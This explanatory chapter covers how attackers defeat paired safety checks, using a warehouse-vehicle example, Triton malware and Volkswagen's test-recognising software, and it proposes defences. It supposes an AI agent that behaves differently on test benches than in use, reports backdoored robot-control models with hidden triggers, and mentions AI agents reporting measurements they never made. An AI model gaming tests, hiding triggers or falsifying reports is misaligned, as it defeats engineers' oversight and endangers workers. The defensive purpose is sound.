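Two safeguards work well against accidents because the same situation seldom defeats both, but an attacker can look for one that does. Suppose a warehouse vehicle can meet a million different situations, all equally common. The learned driving software fails in 1,000 of them and the braking rule fails in 1,000, but both fail in only one. By chance, that situation comes up on average once in a million encounters. An attacker who finds and recreates it, perhaps by leaving a certain object in an aisle, can cause a collision every time.

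An attacker also weakens Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a "possibly perfect" braking rule. In the warehouse example, the bound of one collision in 20,000 emergency stops was based on the driving software failing once in 1,000 stops and a 5% chance that the rule has a flaw. If an attacker can make the driving software fail at will, the bound rises to 5%. A perfect rule would still prevent every collision, but only if the attacker cannot change the rule or falsify its sensor readings.

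### Malware in a safety controller

Many chemical plants have a separate safety controller that shuts the process down when conditions become dangerous. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against such controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute. The attackers moved through the plant's office and control networks to its safety system, where the malware gave them remote control of the controllers. According to the indictment summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally.

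The attack failed because the malware had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly, the plant shut down automatically, and the investigation uncovered the malware. Shutting down after an unexplained anomaly was good design, but it is weak evidence that the controllers could resist a better attack, because the attackers' own mistakes caused the anomaly. Attackers, unlike hardware faults such as a loose connector, can also change their behaviour after engineers find them, and these attackers later broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

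The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security pointed out in an alert that disabling a safety controller does not cause an accident by itself, because the controller does not run the process. People get hurt if the process also goes wrong. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a technical analysis of the same malware, considers it very likely that someone had developed a second tool to disrupt the process, although none had been found.

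Attackers who can disable a safety controller are much more dangerous if they also have a second tool that can cause a fault. For example, if a hypothetical process has a dangerous fault once in ten years and attackers disable its safety controller for 30 days, the chance of a fault in that time is about 0.8%. If they can also cause the fault, the chance is close to 100%.

### Software that recognised its test

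Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests in the laboratory but exceeded the limits on the road. The company admitted how this worked in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. Regulators tested the cars on rollers using published driving patterns, much like a hardware-in-the-loop test with a real car and controller on a simulated road. The cars' software recognised the patterns and switched to a mode that met the nitrogen oxide limits. In normal driving it reduced the emissions controls, and some cars emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

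Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with such software in the United States from 2009 to 2015. In 2012 its engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and that this was damaging their exhaust systems. To improve the software's recognition of tests, they made it start in road mode and also check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during tests on rollers. Volkswagen installed this change in existing cars through an update that employees described to regulators as an improvement. The engineering company IAV, half-owned by Volkswagen, admitted in its own plea agreement with the Department of Justice that its engineers had test-driven cars in the United States to check that the recognition worked.

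Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed Volkswagen's software. A university study did so by measuring three cars on the road, two of which emitted up to about 40 times the limit. California's regulator then asked increasingly detailed questions and ran more tests. Volkswagen gave false explanations for over a year, until August 2015, when an employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that the cars treated emissions differently on test rollers. The next month, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would screen for such software, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

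The company had a commercial reason to cheat. In its larger engines, for example, cleaner exhaust on the road would have used more treatment fluid, and a bigger fluid tank would have taken up boot space. An AI agent could face a similar conflict if its developers reward it for both passing bench tests and speeding up deliveries. It might then produce software that runs cautiously on the bench and fast in the aisles, even if nobody asked for that. Singh and colleagues include the tested system among the possible attackers in their analysis of AI test environments.

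Researchers have also studied robot-control models with a hidden trigger. The models performed normally in ordinary simulated tasks but acted differently when a certain object or visual pattern appeared. The experiments did not establish whether such triggers also work on real robots. An ordinary test would reveal the different behavior only if it happened to include the trigger, which testers have no reason to know about.

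### Five ways past the checks

The table shows how these problems apply to the warehouse vehicles. In their guidance on industrial AI, CISA and its partner agencies also warn that attackers can manipulate AI data and models to bypass safety measures.

| Method | Example | Would the bench reveal it? | Would the braking rule still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | A pallet appears further away than it is | Only if a test includes false data | Only with a sensor that the attacker has not misled |
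| Altered bench result | Someone changes a reaction time of 0.2 s to 0.1 s | No | Yes, if its settings allow for 0.2 s |
| Altered limit | Someone doubles the assumed braking | Only if the test uses the altered setting | No |
| Different file released | The vehicles receive a file that nobody tested | No | Yes, if the file cannot change the rule |
| Software that recognises the bench | It reacts quickly only during tests | Only if the test conditions vary enough | Yes, if it runs separately and allows for the slower reaction |

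The bench and the braking rule can still make up for each other's weaknesses in several rows. A rule that runs on its own controller works the same way whether or not the driving software has detected that it is being tested. But this protection depends on keeping attackers away from the rule's sensor, settings and connection to the brakes.

### Separate sensors, stops and limits

If the driving software and the braking rule use the same laser scanner, one false reading can defeat both. Singh and colleagues make the general point that a runtime monitor is not independent of the learned component if the two share a vulnerable sensor. Adding a second type of sensor makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to make both sensors give consistent false readings.

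The vehicle can also check whether its readings fit its own movement. At 2.9 m/s it travels 0.29 m in 0.1 s, so a stationary pallet should get 0.29 m closer. If the reported distance stays at 2.0 m, the reading may be false, but a vehicle ahead moving at the same speed would produce the same reading. It can also be hard to tell an attack from a worn sensor without independent knowledge of the real situation. Whatever the cause, the vehicle can slow down whenever its two distance sensors disagree.

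The stop command needs its own path to the brakes. Suppose the braking rule sends its command through the same message queue as the camera data. If 50 messages are waiting and each takes 20 ms to process, the command waits one second and the vehicle travels 2.9 m before the brakes receive it. An attacker or an ordinary fault could cause this delay by flooding the queue. Giving stop commands priority would help with congestion, but not if the program handling the queue has crashed or the attacker controls it. For this reason, Singh and colleagues do not count a software stop behind a blocked queue as an independent physical boundary.

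A wired stop circuit avoids the queue. If its relay opens in 20 ms, the vehicle travels only about 6 cm before the brakes begin to engage. Singh and colleagues recommend testing such a circuit with delayed and outdated commands, measuring how fast the relay responds, and checking that the software does not silently regain control afterwards. The circuit must also have its own trigger, because a relay that waits for the driving software to report danger has the same weakness as the queue.

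Changing one setting can disable the speed cap without causing an obvious fault. If someone enters a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² instead of 3, the calculated cap rises from 2.9 to 3.8 m/s. The vehicle's normal speed is 3 m/s, so the cap would never take effect, and someone could mistake a log with no interventions for a sign that the vehicle is operating safely. The AI agent should therefore not have write access to the safety settings, and the motor controller can have a separate maximum speed that ordinary updates cannot change.

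These permissions work only if an attacker cannot act as an authorised engineer. Later versions of the controllers that Triton targeted accept only digitally signed programs, but CISA warns that this is not a complete defence. The signing certificates are on the engineers' workstation, so an attacker who controls that computer could sign a malicious program.

The FBI also recommends locked cabinets, an isolated safety network, and an alarm whenever a controller's key switch is in programming mode. A one-way gateway can send data out of the safety network without letting commands in. The gateway protects only that connection, so the FBI advises scanning USB drives and never connecting the safety workstation to another network.

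### Linking the test record to the released file

A release manager needs to know that the vehicles will receive the same file that passed testing. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash. The test bench can record the hash of the file it tested and sign the record with a digital key. The vehicle then installs a file only if its hash matches a signed, approved record.

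The bench should create the record itself, with a key that the AI agent cannot read, since AI agents in the radio experiment reported measurements they had never made. Each record can also include the hash of the previous one, so that deleting a failed run breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole archive could recalculate every hash, so the company needs to keep a copy of the latest hash on a separate system.

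A genuine record can still describe the wrong test. If someone sets the simulated braking deceleration to 4 m/s² instead of 3, the slow update stops from 3 m/s in 1.73 m and passes with a margin of almost 0.3 m. Checking the signature and the file would not reveal the change, so the record must also include the plant model, the bench settings and the safety limits. Engineers should fix the list of required tests in advance, or someone could run 100 tests and submit only the best 20. Repeating a random selection of tests on another bench would help expose other manipulation.

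The veto gate makes false records harder to exploit. Singh and colleagues rate a safety claim by its weakest necessary piece of evidence, so an attacker gains nothing by improving evidence that is already strong. To get the slow update released, the attacker has to falsify the failed bench result. Engineers can therefore focus on protecting the mandatory checks.

A hash check can catch a change made after testing, but it cannot show that the tested file was harmless. If an attacker changes the file before testing, the bench and the vehicles receive the same malicious file and the hashes match. The Department of Justice alleges that Russian intelligence officers hid malware called Havex inside legitimate updates for industrial control software between 2012 and 2014, and that they used this and other methods to install malware on more than 17,000 devices. Hashes would not have exposed Volkswagen's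 software, because the same program contained both the test mode and the road mode.

### Making the test harder to recognise

Software can recognise a bench from any detail that stays the same. The warehouse bench might always start with a straight aisle, place the pallet at the same spot, or send sensor readings without noise. Engineers can vary these details and keep some scenarios hidden from the AI agent. They also need to replace the hidden scenarios regularly, because an agent that sees the result of each attempt can gradually adapt to them. However, Singh and colleagues note that hidden tests are harder for outsiders to reproduce.

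Comparing bench results with real driving is a stronger defence, because if the software treats all real driving as a test, it will behave well there too. If the bench shows a reaction time of 0.1 s and the vehicles take 0.2 s, a few dozen stops will probably reveal the difference. A rare difference takes longer to find. If the software reacts slowly in only one emergency stop in 1,000, a fleet that makes 200 emergency stops a day needs about 15 days to have a 95% chance of recording at least one slow stop.

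These measurements must not come from the software under test, which could report a false reaction time. A separate recorder can log when the obstacle came into range and when the brake pressure rose. The recorder needs protection too, but it can be much simpler than the driving software.

### What separation costs

Every separate part needs maintenance, and safety parts can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the stop relay sticks closed about once in 20 years of use per vehicle. If staff test it once a year, a stuck relay remains undetected for six months on average:

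share of vehicles without a working stop = 1/20 × 1/2 = 2.5%

In a fleet of 50, that is about one vehicle at any time. Monthly tests reduce the share to 0.2% but require 600 tests a year across the fleet. A second distance sensor that causes as many needless stops as the first would also raise the fleet's total from 20 a day to about 40.

Isolation can also delay security fixes. Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers that Triton targeted, released a corrected version in June 2018. Almost four years later, the FBI reported that vulnerable older versions were still in use. The FBI did not give the reason, but updating an isolated controller usually requires an engineer to visit and may require shutting down the plant.

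The warehouse would face a smaller version of this problem if changing a speed limit required a key in each vehicle. At 15 minutes per vehicle, updating the fleet would take 12.5 hours of work. That would delay lowering the speed limit, which is the quick fix for dark pallets.

One solution is to let staff lower the limit remotely but require the key to raise it. An attacker who gained remote access could then slow the vehicles but not speed them up. If the lowest setting were zero, the attacker could stop all 50 at once, some of them in front of fire exits. A minimum of 0.3 m/s would let them move slowly out of the way, and the separate braking rule could still stop them when a person is in their path.
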